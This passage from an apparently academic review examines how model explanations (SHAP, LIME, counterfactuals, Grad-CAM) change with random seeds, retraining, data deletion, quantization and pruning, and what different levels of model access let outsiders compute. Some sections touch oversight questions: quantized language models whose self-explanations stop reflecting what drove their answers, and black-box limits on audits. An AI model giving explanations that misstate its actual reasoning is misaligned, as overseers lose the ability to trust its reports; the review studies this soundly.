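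They trained 100 models for each setting, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets (ISOLET spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms) and a ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was nearly the same whichever of these factors varied. On ISOLET with the smallest batch size, it stayed between 86.2% and 86.4%. Individual models' accuracy differed more when the initial weights varied (a standard deviation of 1.6 points) than when the data order (1.2) or dropout (0.9) varied.

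On the tabular datasets, models generally disagreed most in their predictions and explanations when their initial weights varied. Varying the data order or dropout gave more consistent attributions. The pattern was similar for gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and a method that covers parts of the input. On the image datasets, the differences between sources of randomness were much smaller. It is unclear whether the images or the ResNet caused this, because the study never trained both kinds of network on the same data.

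Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and was usually below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. Ambiguity can be much higher than the disagreement between any two models, because one differing prediction is enough to make an example ambiguous. Two models with 86% accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of images, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree.

Some of the disagreement about reasons may also arise because cross-entropy doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. Cross-entropy therefore leaves that amount undetermined, and it can depend on the initial weights. The amount cancels in the difference between two logits, so explaining that difference would show how much of the disagreement it causes.

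Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, looked for the effect in 2,131 real driving scenes. Their models had to identify which object, such as a pedestrian or another car, caused the vehicle's action. They studied 100 boosted-tree models, all within 2% of each other in performance, and 32 graph neural networks within 5% of the best. Within each group, they measured how well the models' SHAP rankings of about 40 features agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. With 32 models, 0.07 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.04 between pairs of models.

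For correct predictions alone, W rose to 0.40 and 0.14. The rise for the graph networks may be partly artificial, because even random rankings produce a high W if only a few models get a scene right. With a single model, W is always 1.

Spieker and colleagues found it reassuring that models agreed better on the most influential features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, but they assumed that a model is equally likely to call a feature important or unimportant. When only one feature in 42 can count as important, models that choose it at random still agree on nearly all the features. Their formula would give such models a kappa of about 0.91, or 0.58 if five features can count as important. The reported agreement could therefore be little better than chance.

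### Separating the model's seed from the explainer's

Hwang and colleagues designed their study to separate differences between models from noise in SHAP itself, which the driving study does not do. They use "explanation multiplicity" for the different explanations that one prediction can get when someone reruns the same training and explanation procedure. They write an explanation as $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$, where the model seed $s_m$ controls training and the explainer seed $s_e$ controls which background rows SHAP draws. They varied each seed over five runs while holding the other fixed, then compared all ten pairs of those runs for every person in the test data.

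They measured disagreement in three ways. Euclidean distance compares the sizes of the scores. Top-3 Jaccard distance is 1 minus the fraction of features in either top-three list that appear in both, so replacing one feature gives $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. Rank-biased overlap compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the top of the list.

Each distance was compared with random references to judge whether it was large. For score sizes, a Dirichlet model divides a fixed total at random among the features, giving more to one group than to the rest. For rankings, a Mallows model shuffles a shared order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^s$, where $s$ is the number of feature pairs that are reversed relative to the shared order. At $q = 0.4$, each additional reversed pair makes a ranking 0.4 times as likely.

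The table shows how often two runs disagreed when only the explainer seed changed. The model was an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, and SHAP used 100 random background rows:

| Dataset | Rows | Different top three | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 24% | – |

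Almost none of these differences exceeded the random reference when measured by Euclidean distance. Small changes in scores can reorder nearly tied features. For example, six features might score 0.053, 0.052, 0.051, 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048 in one run, and the same values in reverse order in the next. The distance between the two runs is only 0.008, but their top-three lists have no features in common.

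The measures contrast partly because of how their thresholds are set. For Give Me Some Credit, the Dirichlet formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 because it compares two unrelated allocations of the total. The top-three threshold is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The percentages in the table are easier to interpret because they count how often the answer changed. Whether a change matters depends on how the explanation is used. Swapping nearly tied features is harmless to someone who reads the scores, but it changes the letter sent to a rejected applicant who sees only the top three reasons.

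Changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer seed on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. This would make sense if more data makes retrained models more alike but doesn't reduce the noise from drawing 100 background rows. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and there were exceptions for some models. On German Credit, the software also drew random subsets of features, and the explainer seed did not control those draws.

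More computation can reduce noise in SHAP but not differences between models. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, raising the background data from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of top-three feature lists that changed from 49% to 19%. But explaining the predictions for 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor with 100 rows, and using 1,600 rows requires 16 times as many model queries.

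### When retraining breaks advice

Retraining is a bigger problem for counterfactuals because people act on them. Suppose a bank approves a loan if income plus savings, in thousands of pounds, reaches 40. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £8,000 scores 38, so the bank tells her that raising her income by £2,000 would get the loan approved. While she works towards this, the bank retrains its model on newer data. It now approves a loan if 0.9 times income plus 1.1 times savings reaches 38.5:

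| Income | Savings | Old score (needs 40) | New score (needs 38.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £8,000 | 38, rejected | 35.8, rejected |
| £32,000 | £8,000 | 40, approved | 37.6, rejected |
| £33,000 | £8,000 | 41, approved | 38.5, approved |

The advice was exactly right for the old model, but it brought her only to the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary was enough to invalidate it. Advice to earn £3,000 more would have worked with both models, though that was more than the old model required.

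Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how well such safety margins work. They generated counterfactuals for small neural networks on four tabular datasets, then checked them against eight kinds of changed model, including networks with a new seed, with some training rows deleted or with slightly altered weights. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all eight, and the average change they asked for, with each feature scaled by its typical spread. HELOC is a dataset of home credit applications:

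| Method | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: change | Breast cancer: still valid | Breast cancer: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search (Wachter and colleagues) | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| Nearest suitable training example | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| APΔS: tests small random weight changes | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE: tests 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RobX: seeks regions with stable outputs | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
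| RobX, stricter setting | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

On HELOC, nearly half of the standard counterfactuals failed, even though each kind of model change altered, on average, at most about 5% of predictions on ordinary test cases. Standard counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, unlike most ordinary test cases. The number of predictions an update changes is therefore a poor guide to how much counterfactual advice it invalidates.

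Robust counterfactuals usually required larger changes to the input, but not always. On HELOC, APΔS's counterfactuals required smaller changes than those from the standard search and stayed valid much more often when the model changed. However, a robustness guarantee is only useful if it covers the updates the bank will make. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid after the small weight changes it was designed for, but only 11% did after training with a new seed. It also returned no answer for about 10% of requests on this data.

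Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, aim to cover the Rashomon set itself. For a linear model with weights $\hat\theta$, they approximate the set by an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a counterfactual $x$ is

$$\hat\theta^\top x - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, x^\top H^{-1} x},$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. The counterfactual is robust if this worst score still passes the threshold. Where the data determine the weights well, $H$ is large and the margin is small. In the loan example, a margin of 1 point would raise the advice from £2,000 to about £3,000. Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger $\epsilon$ always means a larger change for the applicant. For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only the last layer's weights, so the guarantee does not extend to full retraining.

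In tests on a diabetes dataset, 98% of ElliCE's counterfactuals were valid for every retrained network, at an average distance of 2.15 from the original inputs. For ROAR, an older method, 86% were valid, at an average distance of 1.86. On networks with deliberately perturbed weights, ElliCE's validity stayed at 98% but its average distance rose to 3.22, while ROAR's validity fell to 31%.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that lets the user choose how strongly an ensemble of models must favour the desired outcome on average. Here too, requiring more agreement moves the counterfactual further from the decision boundary.

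### Deleted data and popular advice

A bank may also have to retrain because people ask it to delete their data, as European law allows. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, found that removing one or two training rows could invalidate up to 95% of the counterfactuals from common methods. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most damaging rows. In linear regression, deleting row $i$ changes the weights by

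$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-i} = (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_{ii}},$$

where $X$ contains all the training rows, $r_i$ is the model's error on row $i$ and $h_{ii}$ measures how unusual that row is. Unusual people whom the model predicts badly therefore matter most. By contrast, when Kostrzewa and Zięba deleted 1% to 10% of the rows at random, predictions changed in only 1.9% of test cases. Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right...*, propose counterfactuals that withstand even worst-case deletions, with a proven limit on the extra cost for linear and some non-linear models.

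Advice can also stop working because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that screens software engineers and tells rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Applicants can fake this activity with automatic tools. If many do, activity stops predicting skill, and the next model no longer uses it. Advice to earn a relevant degree should stay valid longer because the degree improves the applicant's skill. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome.

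A safety margin does not solve this problem, because even doubling someone's GitHub activity will not change the output of a model that ignores it. The proposed solution has a drawback too, since it requires someone to know which features are causes, and the training data alone usually cannot show this.

### Averaging, reporting ranges or fixing one model

Averaging explanations is a good way to reduce noise from the explainer. If the model is fixed, averaging SHAP over many background samples brings the scores closer to those for the full background data and requires only more computation. Averaging over retrained models, however, changes what the explanation describes. Gradients and Shapley values are additive, so the average explanation of 100 models is exact for a model that averages their 100 outputs. But if only one of the 100 is deployed, the average may assign importance to features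 that model doesn't use.

An average can also hide disagreement, so Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing the spread with it, or how often each feature reaches the top. Hwang and colleagues give such a report for one applicant whom a model rated a bad credit risk with 94% probability. Over five runs with the same model, savings ranked between first and fourth, and credit history between third and eleventh. No feature ranked in the top three in four or more runs. This was unusual, because the typical applicant in that dataset had three such features. Ranges show variation that a single run can't, but they take several times as much computation and can leave an applicant without a clear reason to act on.

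*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes showing only statements that hold for every good model, such as "income counted in favour" or "income mattered more than age". Where models disagree about which of two features mattered more, the explanation leaves them unranked. The explanation therefore loses detail as more models have to agree. This approach is better suited to a scientist who wants conclusions about the data than to an applicant who wants to know why a particular model rejected her.

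Keeping one trained model fixed gives a definite explanation. Apicella and colleagues advise recording the seeds for initial weights, data order and dropout separately, along with the software and hardware, because one general seed may not reproduce a training run. But reproducing an explanation doesn't make the choice of model less arbitrary, and a company could try many seeds and keep the model whose explanations look best.

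Differences between models' explanations can also be a sign that the models may behave differently when conditions change, and a developer who examines only one model would miss it. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes decision policies that behaved identically under formal checks but had different attributions, and whose behaviour diverged once conditions changed. A developer could therefore compare several models before release, then deploy and explain one. Keeping that model frozen would protect earlier advice, but the bank could not then correct the model or remove the influence of deleted data. The bank could instead promise to honour each counterfactual for a stated period, so that it, rather than the applicant, would bear the risk of retraining.

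## Compressing a model before release

Even a developer who never retrains a model may change it just before release, by compressing it so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides a weight $w$ by a step size $s$, rounds the result and limits it to the range from −8 to 7:

$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-8,\,7\bigr).$$

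Quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed step and clips weights that fall outside a set range. With a step of 0.2 and a maximum of 1.4, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 2.1 becomes 1.4. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, usually those that seem to matter least. For example, setting the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes to zero turns $(0.8, -0.05, 0.3, 0.01)$ into $(0.8, 0, 0.3, 0)$.

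A compressed model's explanation can be faithful to that model without resembling the original model's explanation. Suppose a model computes $0.34x_1 + 0.26x_2$ and both inputs are 1. Quantization with a step of 0.2 changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.2. The output is still 0.6, but the contributions change from $(0.34, 0.26)$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$. Each pair is exact for its own model, so low resemblance may only mean that the explanation correctly reflects a change in the model. Showing users of the compressed model the original's scores would be a mistake, because those scores understate the effect of removing $x_1$ from the compressed model.

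Some kinds of quantization also interfere with gradient methods. If the software rounds activations as well as weights, the output changes in steps as the input varies, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient methods then need an approximate gradient, while LIME and Kernel SHAP run as before.

### Image networks at 8 and 4 bits

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, avoided this problem by quantizing only the weights. They fine-tuned five image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, and then quantized them to 8 and 4 bits without retraining. The table shows how well the explanation maps of the quantized networks correlated with those of the original networks. The last three columns give LIME's insertion score minus its deletion score, where higher is better.

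| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 / 4 bits | LIME correlation, 8 / 4 bits | LIME fidelity, original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 / 0.975 | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 / 0.958 | 0.963 / 0.831 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 / 0.715 | 0.825 / 0.556 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.384 / 0.284 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
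| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 / 0.593 | 0.228 / 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

At 8 bits, LIME's maps for DenseNet161 hardly changed, but those for EfficientNet-B0 had little in common with the originals. The fidelity scores changed much less, and Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization preserves fidelity even at 4 bits. This is roughly true of Grad-CAM, whose scores changed by less than 0.07 for every network. LIME had exceptions, with VGG19's score falling by a fifth at 4 bits and MobileNetV2's more than doubling.

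The stable scores may also be less reassuring because the study reports no random ranking for comparison. Even a random ranking could score above zero, because the deletion test painted regions black while the insertion test started from a blurred image that still showed some of the content. Four of the five original networks had LIME scores below 0.16, so LIME may have been barely informative both before and after quantization.

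The study also doesn't report how much LIME's maps vary between reruns on the same model, so some of the low correlation for EfficientNet-B0 could come from LIME itself. If the noise in the two maps is independent, a standard correction divides the observed correlation by the typical correlation between reruns. If reruns on EfficientNet-B0 correlated at 0.95, the corrected figure would be 0.24, and quantization would have transformed the explanation. If they correlated at only 0.3, it would be 0.76. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions of this network also had a correlation of only 0.162 with each other, which could result from heavy noise or from the two versions having changed in different ways. DenseNet161's high correlation doesn't rule out heavy noise on EfficientNet-B0, because LIME's noise level depends on the network.

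Grad-CAM gives better evidence because it does not sample randomly. EfficientNet-B0 also came last under Grad-CAM, and Rabbi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues that found the same network highly sensitive to a different kind of quantization. So quantization probably changed EfficientNet-B0 more than the other networks, but 0.228 does not measure how much. Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture, such as the dense connections in DenseNet161. However, the two networks with the lowest LIME correlations are also the smallest of the five, so size could matter too.

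When quantization made a correct prediction wrong, the Grad-CAM maps of the original and quantized networks usually disagreed. On the food images at 8 bits, their average correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.05, depending on the network. Rabbi and colleagues infer that the quantized network relied on different parts of the image. But with only two classes, evidence for one is often evidence against the other. If each map explained its own network's prediction, the maps could be negatively correlated even if both networks relied on the same regions.

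### Counterfactuals and neurons after quantization

Counterfactuals are easier to check because they either work on the quantized model or they don't. In *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026), Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues computed counterfactuals for full-precision models on census, credit and criminal-justice data, then tried them on 4-bit versions trained to cope with quantization. Accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, but 14–18% of the counterfactuals failed. The smallest change that would work also grew by 19–23% on average. Some of this may come from the extra training rather than the rounding. Comparing the 4-bit models with full-precision models given the same extra training would show how much.

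A counterfactual is safe if it clears the decision boundary by a wide enough margin. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the desired outcome minus the highest other logit. If quantization moves every logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the desired one can fall by $\varepsilon$ while the other rises by $\varepsilon$, so the counterfactual survives whenever

$$m > 2\varepsilon .$$

If a loan model's logits are 1.3 for approval and 1.0 for rejection, and compression shifts each by at most 0.1, the worst case is 1.2 against 1.1, and the applicant still gets the loan. If the original logits were only 0.1 apart, the same shifts could change the decision to a rejection.

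Yahyati and colleagues found no failures among counterfactuals that met this condition, but that was guaranteed because they measured the shift at the counterfactual itself. Their more useful result is a training penalty that applies when the quantized model rejects a counterfactual that the original accepts. Combined with a method that gives some layers more bits than others, the penalty cut failures to 5–7% with almost no change in accuracy. On the census data, 12% of counterfactuals failed without the penalty and 6% with it.

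Quantization seems to have less regular effects inside language models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used integrated gradients to count the neurons that contributed most to answers on yes-or-no questions. Going from 16 to 4 bits raised the count from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but lowered it from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. They saw no change drastic enough to discourage quantization. But a count cannot show whether the same neurons still matter, because it would stay the same if an equal number of different neurons replaced them.

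### Pruning studies with conflicting results

Studies of pruning seem to disagree about whether it makes explanations better or worse. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Smaller is Better*. They removed 10–20% of the weights or filters from networks that recognise traffic signs, and used the ROAD deletion test to evaluate gradient maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. On American signs, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered accuracy faster in most pruned networks than in the original, which they interpret as better fidelity. On German signs, the accuracy curves of the pruned and original networks overlapped. They also describe the pruned networks' maps as clearer, but the maps' measured sparsity barely changed and sometimes fell.

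The steeper curves are weak evidence because they come from different models, and the pruned ones may simply be more fragile. The main network for American signs was 97.6% accurate before pruning and 91–95% accurate afterwards. Testing a random ranking on each network would show how much of the difference is due to fragility.

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, largely the same team (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) pruned a ResNet-18 more heavily. They removed 10–70% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. Gradient maps scored best on ROAD with 20% of the weights removed, but integrated gradients improved only beyond 30% and did best at 50–70%. The team also extracted concepts for the class "parachute". Up to 20% pruning, the main concepts showed brightly coloured canopies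 against the sky. From 30% onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and water scenes. Heavy pruning therefore improved one measure of explanation quality but made the network's concepts harder to recognise. The concept analysis covered only one class and relied on visual inspection.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested Grad-CAM on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, removing up to 95% of the weights. Two of their pruning methods, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients to choose which weights to keep before fine-tuning. The other two removed either the smallest weights or random ones from a trained network, without retraining. With SNIP, the heatmaps gradually diverged from the original network's as pruning increased, while their deletion scores stayed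 fairly steady. GraSP's heatmaps changed immediately and then levelled off. Removing the smallest weights had little effect at first, but at high pruning levels both the heatmaps' resemblance to the originals and their fidelity collapsed. Random removal damaged both almost immediately.

Khalid and colleagues measure "stability", the resemblance to the original network, as the overlap between the top 20% of pixels in two maps. Random maps would score about 0.11. Networks pruned with SNIP and GraSP were fine-tuned separately from the original, so their maps might differ from its maps even without pruning. Measuring the overlap between the maps of two unpruned networks trained with different seeds would show the size of this difference. Removing the smallest weights starts from the trained original, which helps explain why the maps hardly changed at first.

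The paper suggests that explanations failed because gradients vanished. With 95% of the smallest weights gone, 99–100% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, compared with 28–66% in the original networks, although many activations remained. Vanishing gradients are a plausible but incomplete cause. Every heatmap was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would not change the map. Either the pattern of the gradients must also have changed, or the numbers must have become too small to compute with. The networks' predictions had also collapsed by then, so a meaningless heatmap could be an accurate description of how they worked.

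### Removing layers from language models

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 32 or 36 layers, without retraining, choosing the layers that changed their input least. They then used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain the models' predictions on 200 texts from each of eight datasets, and averaged the results over three seeds. The table shows some of the LIME results, where higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

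| Layers removed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, science questions: accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 46% | 37% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews: accuracy | 69% | 79% | 77% | 75% | 57% | 52% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
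| Llama-3 8B, yes-or-no questions: accuracy | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Removing more layers usually lowered comprehensiveness, smoothly for multiple-choice questions but erratically for sentiment tasks. On film reviews, Mistral's comprehensiveness was highest with 12 layers removed, but its accuracy was then only 57% on a two-way choice, so the higher score is not good evidence of a better model or a better explanation. Tropeano and colleagues suspect that short labels, often a single token, make the scores more sensitive to noise. But the datasets with short and long labels also involve different tasks, so label length may not be the cause.

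Falling confidence is another possible cause, as they acknowledge. A two-class model that is 95% confident can lose 45 percentage points before it reaches 50%, while one that is 60% confident can lose only 10. Lower confidence therefore tends to reduce both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even if the explanation still picks the right words. This could explain why both scores fell for Mistral on science questions with 16 layers removed.

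It can't easily account for the results for Llama-3 with one layer removed. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.38 to 0.09 and sufficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.35, so by both measures LIME was picking less important words. Accuracy did not change, and both scores recovered when more layers were removed. The result could be an oddity of that version of the model or an error in the run, and the obvious next step would be to repeat it. LIME's agreement with the words people had marked as relevant changed much less than the fidelity scores, so an explanation that still looks sensible after pruning may have become less faithful.

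### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What they removed | Retraining | Explanation methods | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suwal and colleagues, traffic signs | 10–20% of weights or filters | With and without | Gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | Better on one dataset, similar on the other |
| Suwal and colleagues, photographs | 10–70% of weights | Yes | Gradients, integrated gradients | Better, at levels that depend on the method |
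| Khalid and colleagues, medical images | 5–95% of weights | Only with SNIP and GraSP | Grad-CAM | Fairly steady with retraining, collapse at high levels without |
| Tropeano and colleagues, text | 1–16 attention layers | No | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Usually worse, sometimes erratic |

Differences in the amount of pruning explain part of the conflict. In the medical study, removing a small share of the smallest weights did little harm, which is compatible with the traffic-sign results at 10–20% pruning. The results still conflict on whether light pruning improves explanations or leaves them much the same, and fragility could account for the apparent improvement. Retraining probably helps at higher pruning levels because the remaining weights can adapt, but it cannot explain everything, since the curves in the traffic-sign study were also steeper without retraining.

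The choice of metric could lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose masking the top-ranked features cuts an original model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.45 and a pruned model's from 0.6 to 0.3. Comprehensiveness is the absolute drop, so it falls from 0.45 to 0.30 after pruning. The medical study divides the drop by the starting confidence, which gives 0.5 for both models. This may be partly why fidelity looked steadier in the medical images than in the language models. The results also depend on the explanation method. Removing 20% of a ResNet-18's weights produced the best score for gradients but almost no improvement for integrated gradients.

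None of these studies varies the pruning, retraining, metric and explanation method separately, so they cannot show which difference matters most. There is fairly strong evidence that heavy pruning without retraining damages explanations, but the evidence that light pruning makes them more faithful is much weaker and does not justify pruning a model for that reason alone.

### Self-explanations from quantized models

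*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized to 4 and 8 bits by several methods. The effects were modest on average. Text quality fell by up to 4.4% on automatic measures, and fidelity fell by 3.9% for free-text explanations and 1.5% for counterfactual edits.

These averages hide large changes in particular models. The table compares text quality with two tests of fidelity on pairs of sentences. A model scores text quality by deducting points for errors, so 0 is best. The hint test gives the share of explanations that pass a check for whether they reflect a bias added to the prompt. CC-SHAP measures whether the same input words contribute to the answer and the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

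| Model and method | Text quality | Hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.25 → −0.25 | 90.0% → 41.8% | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| Llama3-70B, 4-bit integer | −0.16 → −0.71 | 87.0% → 83.4% | 0.74 → 0.28 |
| Llama3-8B, 4-bit integer | −0.37 → −0.54 | 52.6% → 56.6% | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit integer | −0.47 → −0.39 | 95.6% → 95.4% | 0.88 → 0.88 |

After quantization, Qwen2.5-14B's explanations read as well as before, but the share that passed the hint test fell by more than half. The same version also did badly on the other two datasets, while an 8-bit version made with the same method scored 92.0% on the sentence pairs. But CC-SHAP improved, so the two fidelity measures gave opposite results for one of the largest changes in the study, and a developer who used only one of them could easily miss a problem. CC-SHAP could rise if quantization changed the answer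 and the explanation in similar ways, even if neither mentioned the added bias.

Counterfactual edits raise a different problem, because the study measures both their quality and their fidelity by the share that reverse the model's prediction. For Qwen2.5-7B on sentence pairs, this share rose from 64.8% to between 65.4% and 68.6% in all five quantized versions. The increase could mean that the edits improved or that the quantized models' predictions became easier to change.

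Wang and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. They generally rated explanations from full-precision models higher, by up to 8.5%. These ratings reflect how the text comes across to readers, so they measure quality rather than fidelity. Language models used as judges largely agreed with one another on coherence but not with the human raters, so they are a poor substitute for human ratings here. Larger models kept their fidelity better overall, but even Qwen2.5-72B's CC-SHAP score fell from 0.80 to between 0.55 and 0.71 on a set of common-sense questions.

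### What a developer would have to test again

A developer should test and run explanation methods on the exact compressed version that users will query. The results for Qwen2.5-14B show that two versions of one model can behave very differently, so testing the 8-bit version provides little information about the 4-bit one. The developer should also replace explanations saved from the original model, though checking whether a saved counterfactual still works takes only one query.

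The developer should first rerun the attribution method with several seeds on both models to measure how much the attributions vary between seeds on each. The developer should also repeat deletion and insertion tests on the compressed model, using a random ranking for comparison and checking whether average confidence has changed. If the original model was specially trained to handle masked inputs, the developer should confirm that the compressed model still handles them sensibly. Concept directions and sparse autoencoders should be checked too, because they were fitted to the original model's activations.

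Self-explanations need separate tests of text quality and fidelity, preferably with more than one fidelity test. This testing is especially important for a model given extra training to disclose what influenced it, since Wang and colleagues did not test whether the effects of such training survive quantization. The test data should include enough rare cases. In the medical study, accuracy generally fell earlier for rare conditions than for common ones as pruning increased, which an overall average could hide.

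## What a release lets outsiders explain

After compressing a model, a developer decides how much of it outsiders can reach. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into four kinds. With black-box access, people can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or activations, and white-box access adds everything inside the model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer built and deployed the model, including the training data and the results of internal tests. For explanations, a slightly different division is more useful:

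| What outsiders get | What they can compute directly | What they must approximate or do without |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Self-explanations; whether an edit changes the answer | Probabilities, by sampling many replies |
| Probabilities | LIME, Kernel SHAP, deletion tests | Gradients, by making many small changes to the input |
| Gradients or activations | Gradient maps, integrated gradients, sparse autoencoders; with both, Grad-CAM and TCAV | Methods that need the weights themselves, such as LRP |
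| Full weights | LRP, exact tree SHAP, weight randomisation, tests of compressed copies | The training distribution, using other data |
| Weights and training data | SHAP with the original background data, ROAR, deletion of training rows | The original training run, unless the code and settings are public too |

### From text to weights

For a classifier, the equivalent of text-only access is seeing only the label, which hides small effects. If a bank approves loans at a score of 40, an applicant who scores 38 is rejected, and would still be rejected if an extra £1,000 of income raised the score by less than two points. LIME and SHAP then detect a feature's effect only when changing the feature moves some altered copy of the applicant's data across the boundary. This limits counterfactuals much less. If higher income can only help, and an applicant earning £30,000 would be approved at £40,000,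 repeatedly halving that range finds the required income to the nearest pound in about 14 queries.

A language model that samples its words gives slightly more away, because the share of "yes" replies estimates the probability of "yes". The estimate is expensive, though. Suppose deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers that probability from 70% to 65%. With $n$ replies to each version of the prompt, the standard error of the measured difference is

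$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30 + 0.65\times0.35}{n}},$$

so getting it down to one percentage point takes about 4,400 replies to each version. An interface that returns probabilities needs one query for each.

Probabilities also give the differences between logits, since $\ln p_{\text{cat}} - \ln p_{\text{dog}} = z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}}$. They don't give either logit on its own, but this matters little because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy that training minimizes. In practice, though, an interface may round its probabilities or return them for only the most likely tokens. If a deletion test pushes a class label off that list, the label's new probability is unknown, perhaps in the very case where the deletion had its largest effect.

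Estimating a model's gradients through queries alone is very inefficient. Someone who can only query an image network can estimate its gradient by changing one input value at a time. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the estimate needs 150,529 queries, including one for the original image. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would need about 7.5 million. With direct access to gradients, the first calculation takes one backward pass and the second takes 50. Casper and colleagues make the same point about adversarial attacks, many of which use large numbers of queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would supply trivially. Rounding can also make the estimate useless. If the slope is 2 and the input changes by 0.001, the output moves by 0.002, which is lost when the interface reports only two decimal places. This method doesn't work for a language model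 through a text interface, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

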